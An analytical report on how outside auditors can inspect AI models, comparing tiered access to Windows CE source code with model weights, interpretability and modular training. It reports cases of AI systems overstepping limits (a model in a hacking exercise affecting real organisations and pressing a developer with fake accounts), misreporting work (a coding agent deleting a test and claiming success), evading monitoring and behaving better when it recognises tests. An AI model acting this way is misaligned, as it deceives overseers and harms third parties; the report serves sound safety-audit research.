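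Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, and that auditors will often need more information, such as output probabilities. When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It may well be true of source code, but it doesn't justify withholding a model's weights.

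Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An outside auditor can't test the model separately from the filters around it, so if a filter blocks every request about nerve agents, the auditor doesn't learn what the model would have answered.

Black-box tests have found serious misbehaviour in very capable models. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were switched off, and it had a connection to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)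 reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. At a rate of 9 in 43, ten runs give a 90 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once. The institute found the problem without using gradients, though it needed a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

An auditor can answer some questions without querying the model. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 records of programmers' real work with AI agents for the research group Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting a test it couldn't convert. The records included the agents' written reasoning, in which this agent had noted the deletion, so anyone with the record can establish that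 the claim was false without examining the weights.

### Models that recognise a test

In its report on the British hacking exercise, XenoSpectrum wrote that newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether better training had improved them or they had noticed they were being tested. Good behaviour in a test fits both explanations, so it is reassuring only if there is reason to believe the first.

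Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly, undermines black-box testing in a way that more prompts can't fix. Suppose a model cheats in one real task in 100, but recognises nine tests in ten and never cheats in those. An auditor will see it cheat in one test in 1,000. Running a million tests would give a more precise estimate of this lower rate, not of the real one.

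Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, collects evidence that a model can behave better when its reasoning mentions being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages speculating that it was in a test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2 percent to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5 percent to 18.6 percent.

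Models don't always write such suspicions down. Anthropic examined the activations of an early version of its Mythos model, Mythos Preview, and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent in which the model mentioned it. A newer tool, which translates activations into sentences, found such signs in 16 percent of cases where the model had mentioned nothing. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

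Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to activations by default when they have reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. If a company can suppress its model's evaluation awareness, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show they don't need it.

Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this policy, but the argument is good. A company that has measured unspoken awareness in its own model knows that the chain of thought alone is not enough, so it can hardly claim that outsiders have no use for the activations.

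However, the experiments support less than full white-box access. The o3 result required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which is much less than access to its weights. Nobody knows the true rate of unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview, so nobody can say how accurate the 6.5 percent figure is. Probes can give false alarms, as they did in the sandbagging game, and they can miss things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, even though its own staff have complete access.

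*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Until such methods exist, two auditors with full access to the same model could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

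### What documents add

Auditors also have to judge the company, and a model's weights contain no record of how well the company monitors it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Three METR researchers checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), working only from the company's internal version of the report and without testing the models.

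The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

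This is the most direct evidence on premise 3 from a real audit. Anthropic withheld something from the public, and the reviewers who saw it changed their minds about a question that was also of public interest. Prompting the model could not have replaced those examples, because they concerned the company's monitoring. But Anthropic also wrote the internal report, so the reviewers depended on what it chose to include. It also had the right to veto or redact the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions.

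METR had much more access for a second project that autumn, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

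In this second project, more access gave METR a better-informed opinion, but readers such as insurers can check less of the assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Researchers at both organisations had seen the evidence but remained quite uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

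Records can also show whether something very rare has already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth in August, in transcripts the search had missed, while assembling files for METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and no further incidents of similar severity turned up.

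An auditor who drew 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of seeing any of the four incidents. To find the incidents, someone had to be able to search all the transcripts and know that the overlooked files existed. Anthropic discovered its mistake partly because an outsider had asked for files, which modestly supports letting auditors request records instead of receiving a selection.

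### Which access has answered which question

Premise 3 is false for some audit questions and true for others. An auditor can find out whether a coding agent lies about its work without access to anything that AI companies normally withhold. But the auditor needs to fine-tune a model to find out whether its developer has really removed dangerous knowledge, because an auditor who relies on prompts alone can be confident and wrong. This is a problem for graded access because a safety auditor has to answer nearly all of these questions, and a tier that is enough for one will leave others unanswered.

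The table lists the least access with which anyone has answered each question, even partly. Someone may yet manage with less.

| Audit question | Least access that has answered it | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Do coding agents misreport their work? | Transcripts of real use, with the agents' reasoning | Well; Zhang found severe cases in about 2% of sessions |
| Does a model misbehave often in a certain kind of task? | Black-box access with safeguards off | Well, if the model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test |
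| Does a model have a hidden habit? | Black-box access, including raw text and forced openings | In 58% of runs at best, according to Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Does awareness of being tested change what a model does? | Permission to edit its written reasoning | Well for o3 |
| Does a model recognise tests without mentioning it? | Activations | Roughly; only developers have measured it, and nobody knows the true rate |
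| Has unlearning removed dangerous knowledge? | Fine-tuning | Well when the knowledge comes back; Che and colleagues tested only small models |
| Is a model underperforming on purpose? | Fine-tuning on correct answers from the same test | Partly; it restores full performance but raises false alarms |
| How good is the company's monitoring? | Unpublished internal documents | Partly; the company chose what went into them |
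| Has a very rare incident already happened? | A search of all the company's records | Well, if nobody overlooks any files |
| Does an unknown trigger set off bad behaviour? | None so far | Even full access gives no reliable answer |

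## Separable parts in Windows CE and in trained models

Premise 5 was that an AI system divides into separable parts, as Windows CE did. If so, a developer could withhold the most valuable or dangerous parts, and an auditor could still check the rest.

### How Microsoft divided Windows CE

The clearest division in Windows CE was between the kernel, which Microsoft made for each family of processors, such as ARM, and the OEM adaptation layer (OAL), which each manufacturer wrote for its own hardware. Chips within a family differ in details such as their timers, and Microsoft's *OEM Adaptation Layer (Compact 7)* (2014) describes the OAL as the code that adapts the general kernel to the specific chip.

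Suppose the kernel on the fan controller has to read the time. The controller's chip keeps its clock in a different place from a rival's chip, so each manufacturer writes its own version of a function named OEMGetRealTime, which the kernel calls on both devices. Microsoft doesn't need to know how the clock works, and the manufacturer doesn't need to know why the kernel calls the function.

The OAL also starts the device, saves power, and handles interrupts, which are hardware signals that make the processor stop and deal with something urgent. O'Reilly's *OEM Abstraction Layer*, an extract from a handbook on Windows CE 6.0, explains that the OAL interacts with the kernel through a specific set of functions and control codes.

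In Windows CE 5.0 this boundary existed in the design but not in the finished file. Microsoft's *OEM Adaptation Layer (Windows CE 5.0)* places the OAL "logically" between the kernel and the hardware, but adds that the build process linked the OAL and the kernel into a single executable. As Microsoft's Sue Loh explained in *CE6 OAL* (2006), some manufacturers discovered that their OALs could therefore call undocumented kernel functions. Some of these functions had special rules that outsiders didn't know, and a later kernel fix could break any product that used them.

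In Windows CE 6.0, Microsoft split the file into oal.exe and kernel.dll, with a third file, kitl.dll, for debugging. The kernel and the OAL now exchanged tables of functions, and each could call only the functions in the other's table. Some entries were required for the system to run, while others, such as those for measuring performance, were optional. Loh says the main reason for the split was to make updates easier. Previously, a manufacturer that received a new kernel had to relink it with its OAL, but now it could just distribute the new kernel.dll. According to Microsoft's porting guide (2014), the split also reduced dependencies between the parts.

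Microsoft's *OEM Adaptation Layer (Windows Embedded CE 6.0)* (2010) still describes a single linked file, in the same words as the manual for 5.0. This text is almost certainly left over from 5.0, since Loh and the porting guide both name the separate files.

The move to version 6.0 gives a rough measure of how separate the parts already were. Loh reports that Microsoft's test partners mostly needed between a day and a month to port their hardware-specific software, and that one Microsoft engineer ported a sample OAL in about 15 minutes. She expected the biggest changes in OALs that had called the undocumented functions. These are anecdotes from the seller, but they are consistent with the parts having already been separate for manufacturers who had avoided those functions.

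A manufacturer could work on its OAL with the kernel in binary form because it had a list of everything the kernel offered. The tables would have given a security reviewer less assurance, because they guarded against careless calls but not against hostile code. The OAL ran with the processor's highest privileges, so a hostile OAL could have overwritten the kernel's memory without calling any function.

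Microsoft also barely used this boundary to restrict access, since it opened the whole kernel source in the same release that introduced the split. Windows CE is good evidence that engineers can build separable parts, but weaker evidence that owners will use the divisions between those parts to decide what to withhold.

### The parts of an AI system

Consider an assistant that answers a hospital's questions about medicines. Besides the weights, it has several parts that people designed.

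| Part | What it does in the hospital's assistant | What an outsider could learn from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the probability of each next token | What the model can do, if the outsider can run it |
| Serving code | Runs the weights on chips and picks each token | Whether the calculation is correct |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions, such as "state doses in milligrams" | What the developer asked of the model |
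| Filters | Block requests for lethal doses | Which requests get through |
| Tools | Look up patients' records | What the assistant could read or change |
| Logs | Record past questions and answers | What has already happened |

The developer can disclose most of these parts without the others. A system prompt may be a page of ordinary text, and it contains none of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have already made this kind of disclosure, giving government institutes details of their safety filters. The parts also connect through defined interfaces, as the kernel and the OAL did. A filter, for example, receives text and returns a classification.

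Auditors who approve each part separately may still miss a fault in the whole. Suppose the filter's auditor tests it only in English and finds that it catches every dangerous question. The model's auditor finds that the model answers questions in Welsh just as fluently as in English, which seems to be a strength. A user who asks in Welsh what dose would be lethal then gets an answer. Both auditors' findings were correct, but the hospital would still be wrong to conclude that the assistant was safe.

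### The code that fits a model to its chips

The closest equivalent to an OAL is the part of the serving code that adapts a model to particular chips. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Each type of chip needs its own adjustments, and the company aims for the same answer quality on all three.

Anthropic fell short of that aim in August and September 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who asked a question in English found a Thai or Chinese word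 in the middle of the answer.

The remaining fault is the closest to an OAL problem, because it involved the compiler that translates programs for TPUs. It grew out of an earlier bug in which the system sometimes discarded the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation stored numbers in 16 bits and others in 32. In a simplified case, a 32-bit step finds a top probability of 0.4010, and the next step keeps only tokens at least that likely. But the next step uses 16 bits, where the same probability rounds to about 0.4004, so it discards the most likely token.

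Anthropic had patched this in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and, believing they had fixed the cause, removed the patch. This exposed a worse bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

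Anthropic blames its infrastructure alone for all three faults, so the answers got worse without the models being retrained. An auditor who ran a copy of the weights correctly elsewhere would have seen nothing wrong. The effects also depended on the route to the model, since customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services avoided the two TPU faults and had their requests misrouted much less often. At the initial misrouting rate, an auditor who sent 1,000 requests directly to Anthropic would have had about eight misrouted on average, while one who used Google's service would almost certainly have had none.

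An audit of the product that people use should therefore include this layer. Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so reading the code could reveal problems that testing does not.

As with the toy spam filter, though, an auditor cannot tell from the serving code what the model has learned, because the same code would run an honest model or one that sandbags. In Windows CE, someone who had read both the OAL and the kernel had read the instructions on both sides of the boundary, whereas the serving code runs model weights, which are only numbers.

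### Why the weights resist division

A model's weights are physically easy to divide. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the company spreads each model over tens of chips or more. It could show an auditor the weights on half of them. But chip capacity determines how the weights are divided, so the half the auditor sees might not do anything intelligible by itself.

Suppose part of a model must keep track of three topics using two neurons, units that each hold one number while the model processes a text. It can represent each topic as a direction, like that of a clock hand, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. One neuron holds the horizontal position of the hand's tip, and the other holds the vertical position.

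| Topic of the text | Direction | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Viruses | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a topic, later parts of the model multiply the two neurons' values by that topic's row and add the results. A text about viruses scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for viruses. It scores −0.5 for cooking and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for football. If the model treats negative scores as zero, it identifies the topic correctly.

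Suppose the developer shows an auditor only the first neuron. Its value is −0.5 for both a text about viruses and a text about football, so the auditor cannot tell them apart. With only the second neuron, the auditor could distinguish those two texts, but could not tell a text about cooking from a text about none of the three topics, because the neuron's value is 0 for both.

Deleting a neuron works no better. If the developer deletes the second neuron to stop the model recognising viruses, a text about viruses and a text about football both score 0.25 for each topic. The model can no longer recognise either topic, because neither had a neuron of its own.

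In this arrangement, which researchers call superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many features into a few neurons and then recover them. For three features that are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement in two neurons is the triangle above.

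Sharing causes errors when features occur together. A text about both viruses and football gives −1 and 0, and each topic scores only 0.5. A text about all three topics gives 0 and 0, the same as a text about none of them. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made five features common, a network with two neurons stored only the two most important. When five equally important features were each present only 5 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

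A large model has to recognise a vast number of things, most of which are absent from any one text, so it would likely benefit from using the same neurons for several of them. Elhage and colleagues also note that single-purpose neurons seem rare in large language models. But the triangle shows only that such sharing is possible, and they warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from such small models.

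### Evidence from larger models

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for separable parts in three ordinary language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They measured how active each of 939,008 neurons was on texts from four groups of school and university subjects. A neuron equally active on all four groups would get 25 percent of its activity from each. No neuron got more than 60 percent from a single group. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the activations more than 85 percent of the time, so the information was present, although no set of neurons contained it exclusively.

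The result was very different when the researchers repeated the test with languages. Using English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, they found that about 1 percent of neurons passed the 60 percent mark. They then switched off the 2 percent of neurons most specific to Chinese in the largest model, Mistral 7B. Compared with switching off random neurons, this cut the probability the model gave to the correct next token in Chinese by a factor of about 5,000. In English the probability fell by about 1 percent.

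Even with this clean division, switching off the code-specific neurons also lowered the models' scores on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points, though the problems were in English. The scores are noisy, since one model apparently improved when it lost random neurons, but the effect appeared in all three models. A developer that removed the code neurons to protect programming secrets would also have weakened the model's arithmetic.

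Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a division forms where the training texts differ in their tokens. Chinese and English texts share few tokens, so they train different neurons, whereas a question about cells and one about equations share most of their language. The explanation is plausible, but they studied finished models and did not test it by changing the training data. Their search would also miss a subject that occupies a direction across many neurons, as viruses do in the triangle. This limits what the result shows about reading a subject from the activations, but a direction spread across many neurons doesn't help an owner who wants to hand over some neurons and keep others. Auditors worry far more about subjects such as virology and hacking than about languages such as Spanish.

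*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding where a model seems to store a fact doesn't settle where to change it. The researchers used a method called causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, got right. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the Space Needle, this fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back.

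The layers where tracing located a fact were not the best places to overwrite it, as they should have been if the fact was stored there. Editing worked well in nearly every layer. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. These results come from GPT-J, a small and old model, and overwriting an answer is different from erasing the knowledge behind it. Still, a developer that withheld only the layers where it had located a piece of knowledge could not assume that it had withheld everything relevant, and an auditor who checked only those layers might miss a change elsewhere.

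The effects of training can spread in a similar way. In emergent misalignment, a developer trains a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the model starts giving harmful answers about unrelated matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect with incorrect training data from many domains and in models that had received no safety training.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that after narrow training, some questions drew much worse answers than others. But the training shifted the models' activations in partly the same directions on unrelated questions as on the training task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a part of the model's representations that exists before the narrow training, and cites earlier work in which different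 narrow tasks changed overlapping sets of weights.

An engineer who changed the fan's driver in Windows CE could usually work out which other components depended on it. If a developer retrains the hospital's assistant to write billing code and offers an auditor a test of the billing code alone, the auditor has no list of what else the retraining could have affected. The change is therefore a reason to test the medical answers again.

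### Reading features instead of neurons

Interpretability researchers can reasonably reply that the triangle looks inseparable only if we try to separate it by neuron. Someone who sees both neurons and knows the three directions can read each topic, so the directions may be the real parts of a model.

The sparse autoencoder, one of the tools in the audit experiments, is designed to find them by rewriting a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. For the triangle, it would ideally convert the activations of the two neurons into three numbers, one for each topic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a very small, one-layer language model.

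Later work applied it to larger models and showed that some features control behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a feature that represents a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model behave worse, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Its level could sometimes be used to detect misalignment before ordinary tests showed any harm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back nearly to normal.

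Emergent misalignment is evidence both for and against separable parts in trained models. The behaviour spreads across topics, which makes it hard to confine to one part of the weights, but it also seems to depend on a few directions that an auditor could monitor.

These features could support a new access tier. A developer could run the autoencoder on its own machines and give an auditor the readings for the toxic persona feature, without showing any weights or the other features. This would actually divide what the auditor sees, and Windows CE had no close equivalent.

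The auditor would have to trust the developer a good deal, though. Computing even one reading requires the activations of many neurons, so an auditor who receives only the reading can't check it. The developer also chooses which features to report. If the model has a feature for deceiving auditors and the developer leaves it out, by mistake or on purpose, the readings for the toxic persona may still look fine. And in those audit experiments, the AI auditor often failed to use the features it had.

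The features also don't explain the whole model yet. Researchers can draw an attribution graph, a map of the features that led to one particular answer. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that meaningless connections between features are a central obstacle to getting from such maps to a general understanding of the model. In the triangle, a text about viruses gives cooking a score of −0.5 only because the topics share neurons. A million features would have about 500 billion pairs, and any pair that shares neurons could have such a connection. An auditor might therefore learn why a model refused one request for a nerve agent without learning what would make it comply with another.

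### Training a model to have removable parts

Another reply is that ordinary weights don't divide, but developers could train models whose weights do. A developer can control which weights each text changes during training. Imagine a model with ten weights, the last of which the developer reserves for virology. When a text is about viruses, the developer lets only the tenth weight change. On other texts, the developer switches the tenth weight off, so the other nine are trained to work without it. After training, setting the tenth weight to zero should remove most of what the model learned about viruses.

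*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the general method. In one test, the researchers directed what a model learned when predicting the word "California" to a single place in its activations. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same place, although nobody had directed them there, an effect the researchers call absorption. No developer can label every dangerous sentence in its training data, but absorption suggests that what a model learns from unlabelled sentences will tend to end up in the same place as what it learns from labelled ones.

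In their largest test, the knowledge separated less cleanly. They directed 20 words related to virology to a reserved region of a model and then deleted the region. At first, the deletion hurt the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on virology. After a short repair on ordinary text and a little retraining on virology, average error remained 0.182 higher on virology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text, a roughly sixfold difference.

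*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the technique as selective gradient masking, which works much like the ten-weight example. The researchers trained a model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. An attacker retraining the model on biology needed 350 steps to restore that knowledge, compared with 50 for a finished model treated with a standard unlearning method. The model made with the new method matched one that had never seen any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

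They also measured how much knowledge leaks into the weights that are supposed to stay free of it. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part of the model, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew, although the largest in that test had only 64 million weights. In the Wikipedia test, the method slowed the learning of everything else by 5 or 6 percent.

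The newest method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), most resembles Microsoft's tiers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a shared core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off for each customer, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. For example, a vaccine laboratory could have the virology module without the nuclear physics module.

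Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with training a separate model for each kind of customer and leaving out the forbidden texts. For five versions, GRAM came close to the same results with a fifth of the training compute. It also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half the texts, GRAM left the model about as good at the forbidden topics as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training, while leaving out the labelled texts left it about as good as one 85 percent of the way through. The 60 percent figure understates the removal, because much of predicting any text is predicting grammar and common words, which the core has to learn anyway.

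Another approach, *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), divides a model by who owns the data. Each data owner takes a copy of a model trained on public text, freezes most of it, and trains one new module on its own private texts. FlexOlmo then combines the modules into a single model. The combined model averaged 52.4 on benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The researchers simulated the owners, using texts such as news, mathematics and Reddit posts. When they dropped the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed at other tasks. Dropping a module also removes its owner's data with unusual certainty, because no other part of the model was trained on that data.

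Many large models already have modules of a sort, because they use a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. Ordinary experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than in subjects such as virology or law. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) restricted the router to a shared pool of experts for all the tokens in a document, and groups for subjects such as mathematics emerged without any labels. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, their model lost about 1 percentage point on tests of that subject, compared with about 10 for an ordinary mixture of experts.

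All five methods leave a good deal of the model in common.

| Method | Largest model tested | What decides the division | What the parts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion weights | Labels on chosen words | Everything outside the reserved region |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Labels on articles | Nearly all of each layer |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Labels on documents | A large core |
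| FlexOlmo | 37 billion | Who owns the data | The public model |
| EMO | 14 billion | The router, one document at a time | The attention layers and one expert that is always active |

### What removable parts would do for an auditor

These results show that neural networks can have separable parts. Models built with these methods also resemble Windows CE more than ordinary models do, because in most of the methods someone chooses the boundaries between parts in advance and training enforces them.

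Separable parts are still far from providing a working tier for the most capable models. Roland and colleagues found that the separation improved with size up to 5 billion weights, but they did not test whether it holds at the scale of leading models or survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Emergent misalignment is a reason for caution, since it shows that a little later training can have wide effects. Developers also cannot apply GRAM to a model they have already trained. Some abilities may be too entangled for any method to separate, such as knowledge of how to make a vaccine and knowledge of how to make a weapon.

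A larger difficulty for audits is that these methods mainly separate knowledge of a topic. The developer could switch off a module containing knowledge of nerve agents, as Microsoft left other companies' drivers out of its source releases, so that an auditor could examine the model's general behaviour without access to that knowledge. But the auditor's findings would then apply to the model with the module off. A trusted laboratory would use the model with the module on, and someone would have to audit that version too. Because each module can be on or off, four modules give 16 versions and 20 give more than a million.

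Deception is harder for an auditor to find because it isn't a topic. A developer can label articles about viruses but doesn't know which texts might teach a model to sandbag. The tendency could be in the shared core, which every version of the model includes, and then removing modules would not expose it.

Cloud and colleagues tried to separate behaviours in a toy setting. They trained an agent to walk around a grid of 25 squares towards either a diamond or a ghost, and sent the two habits to different modules. Even when they could see which one the agent had reached in only a small fraction of cases, switching on the diamond module produced an agent that mostly went for diamonds. This is encouraging, but the experimenters knew both habits in advance, and an auditor often wants to find a habit that nobody has thought of.

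### The form of premise 5 that survives

Premise 5 is true of the software around a model. A developer can disclose the system prompt, filters, tools, logs and serving code separately, and an auditor can check something useful in each, as long as someone also tests the whole system.

Model weights trained in the ordinary way don't have separable parts, at least for the subjects that matter most to a safety audit. Nobody has found a part containing a model's knowledge of virology that the owner could withhold or share separately. The closest thing to a natural division is between languages and code, which is not much use to an auditor.

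A developer can train a model to have separable parts. If the developer chooses the topics before training and labels enough of the text, it can later withhold much of the model's knowledge of those topics with little effect on the rest. Researchers have shown this for models with up to a few billion weights, and FlexOlmo extends a similar result to 37 billion weights when the parts are divided by who owns the data. Because the divisions must be chosen before training, they are much more useful for deciding what customers may do with a model than for deciding what an auditor needs to see.

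Microsoft graded access to Windows CE by how many of the source files it shared. The developer of an ordinary model has to keep the weights together, so it must instead grade access by which calculations an auditor may run, which changes they may try, and which results they may take away.

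## Inspecting a model without receiving a copy

A company that licensed the Windows CE source code kept a copy on its own computers. Microsoft couldn't watch how the company used it, so it relied on the licence, which barred uses such as helping a rival operating system. A licensee that broke the terms risked being sued and losing the products it had built on the code.

A contract protects model weights much less well than source code. Someone who copied part of the Windows CE source still had to make a product out of it, but a model's weights are already the finished product. With suitable computers, a thief can run the model and remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. The developer can sue, but it can't get the file back. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended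 up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The alternative is to let the auditor examine the whole model where it is stored and to control what they take away. Microsoft gave governments this kind of access to the Windows source, which officials read on Microsoft's servers or in its buildings. Windows CE licensees did not get their access this way.

### The risks of each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training another model on the original's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one. Model manipulation changes the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor. A jailbreak bypasses a model's safety training without changing the model. The other three are ordinary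 computer security problems: someone exposes a file by accident, someone steals an evaluator's credentials, or an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends.

The table gives their ratings. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it helps a little or indirectly. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
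|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
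| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, which the researchers call indicative, and they don't cover the likelihood of an attack. Access to outputs is rated high for jailbreaks, for example, but every customer already has that access, so the rating is little reason to deny auditors access.

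Reading the internals has a high theft-risk rating in the matrix because someone who can read the weights can copy them. The matrix doesn't distinguish between an auditor who holds the weights and one who can only run calculations on them. But the researchers recommend protected hardware and environments that block exports as defences against theft, so the risk should be lower for the second auditor, though nobody has measured by how much.

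The ordinary risks in the right-hand columns remain however good those defences are. In August 2025, attackers stole the digital keys of a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts and used them to take large amounts of customer data. An evaluation firm with a key to an unreleased model could be a similar weak point.

### What shallow access gives away

Tiered access protects a secret only if a party with shallow access can't work out the secret from what it is allowed to see, but language models do leak secrets in this way.

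A hypothetical model with a three-word vocabulary computes two hidden numbers, a and b, before it answers. It scores "yes" as a, "no" as b and "maybe" as a + b. A customer who sees the scores 2, 1, 3, then −1, 4, 3, then 5, 2, 7 will notice that the third is always the sum of the first two. The customer then knows, without seeing a or b, that the three scores are computed from only two numbers.

A real model works the same way on a larger scale. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) considers a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, meaning that it computes 4,096 numbers just before scoring the tokens. The final layer multiplies those numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce 100,000 scores. However many answers the model gives, at most 4,096 of the score lists can be independent, and every other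 list is a weighted sum of those. Someone who collects enough full lists can therefore work out the hidden width, which many developers keep secret.

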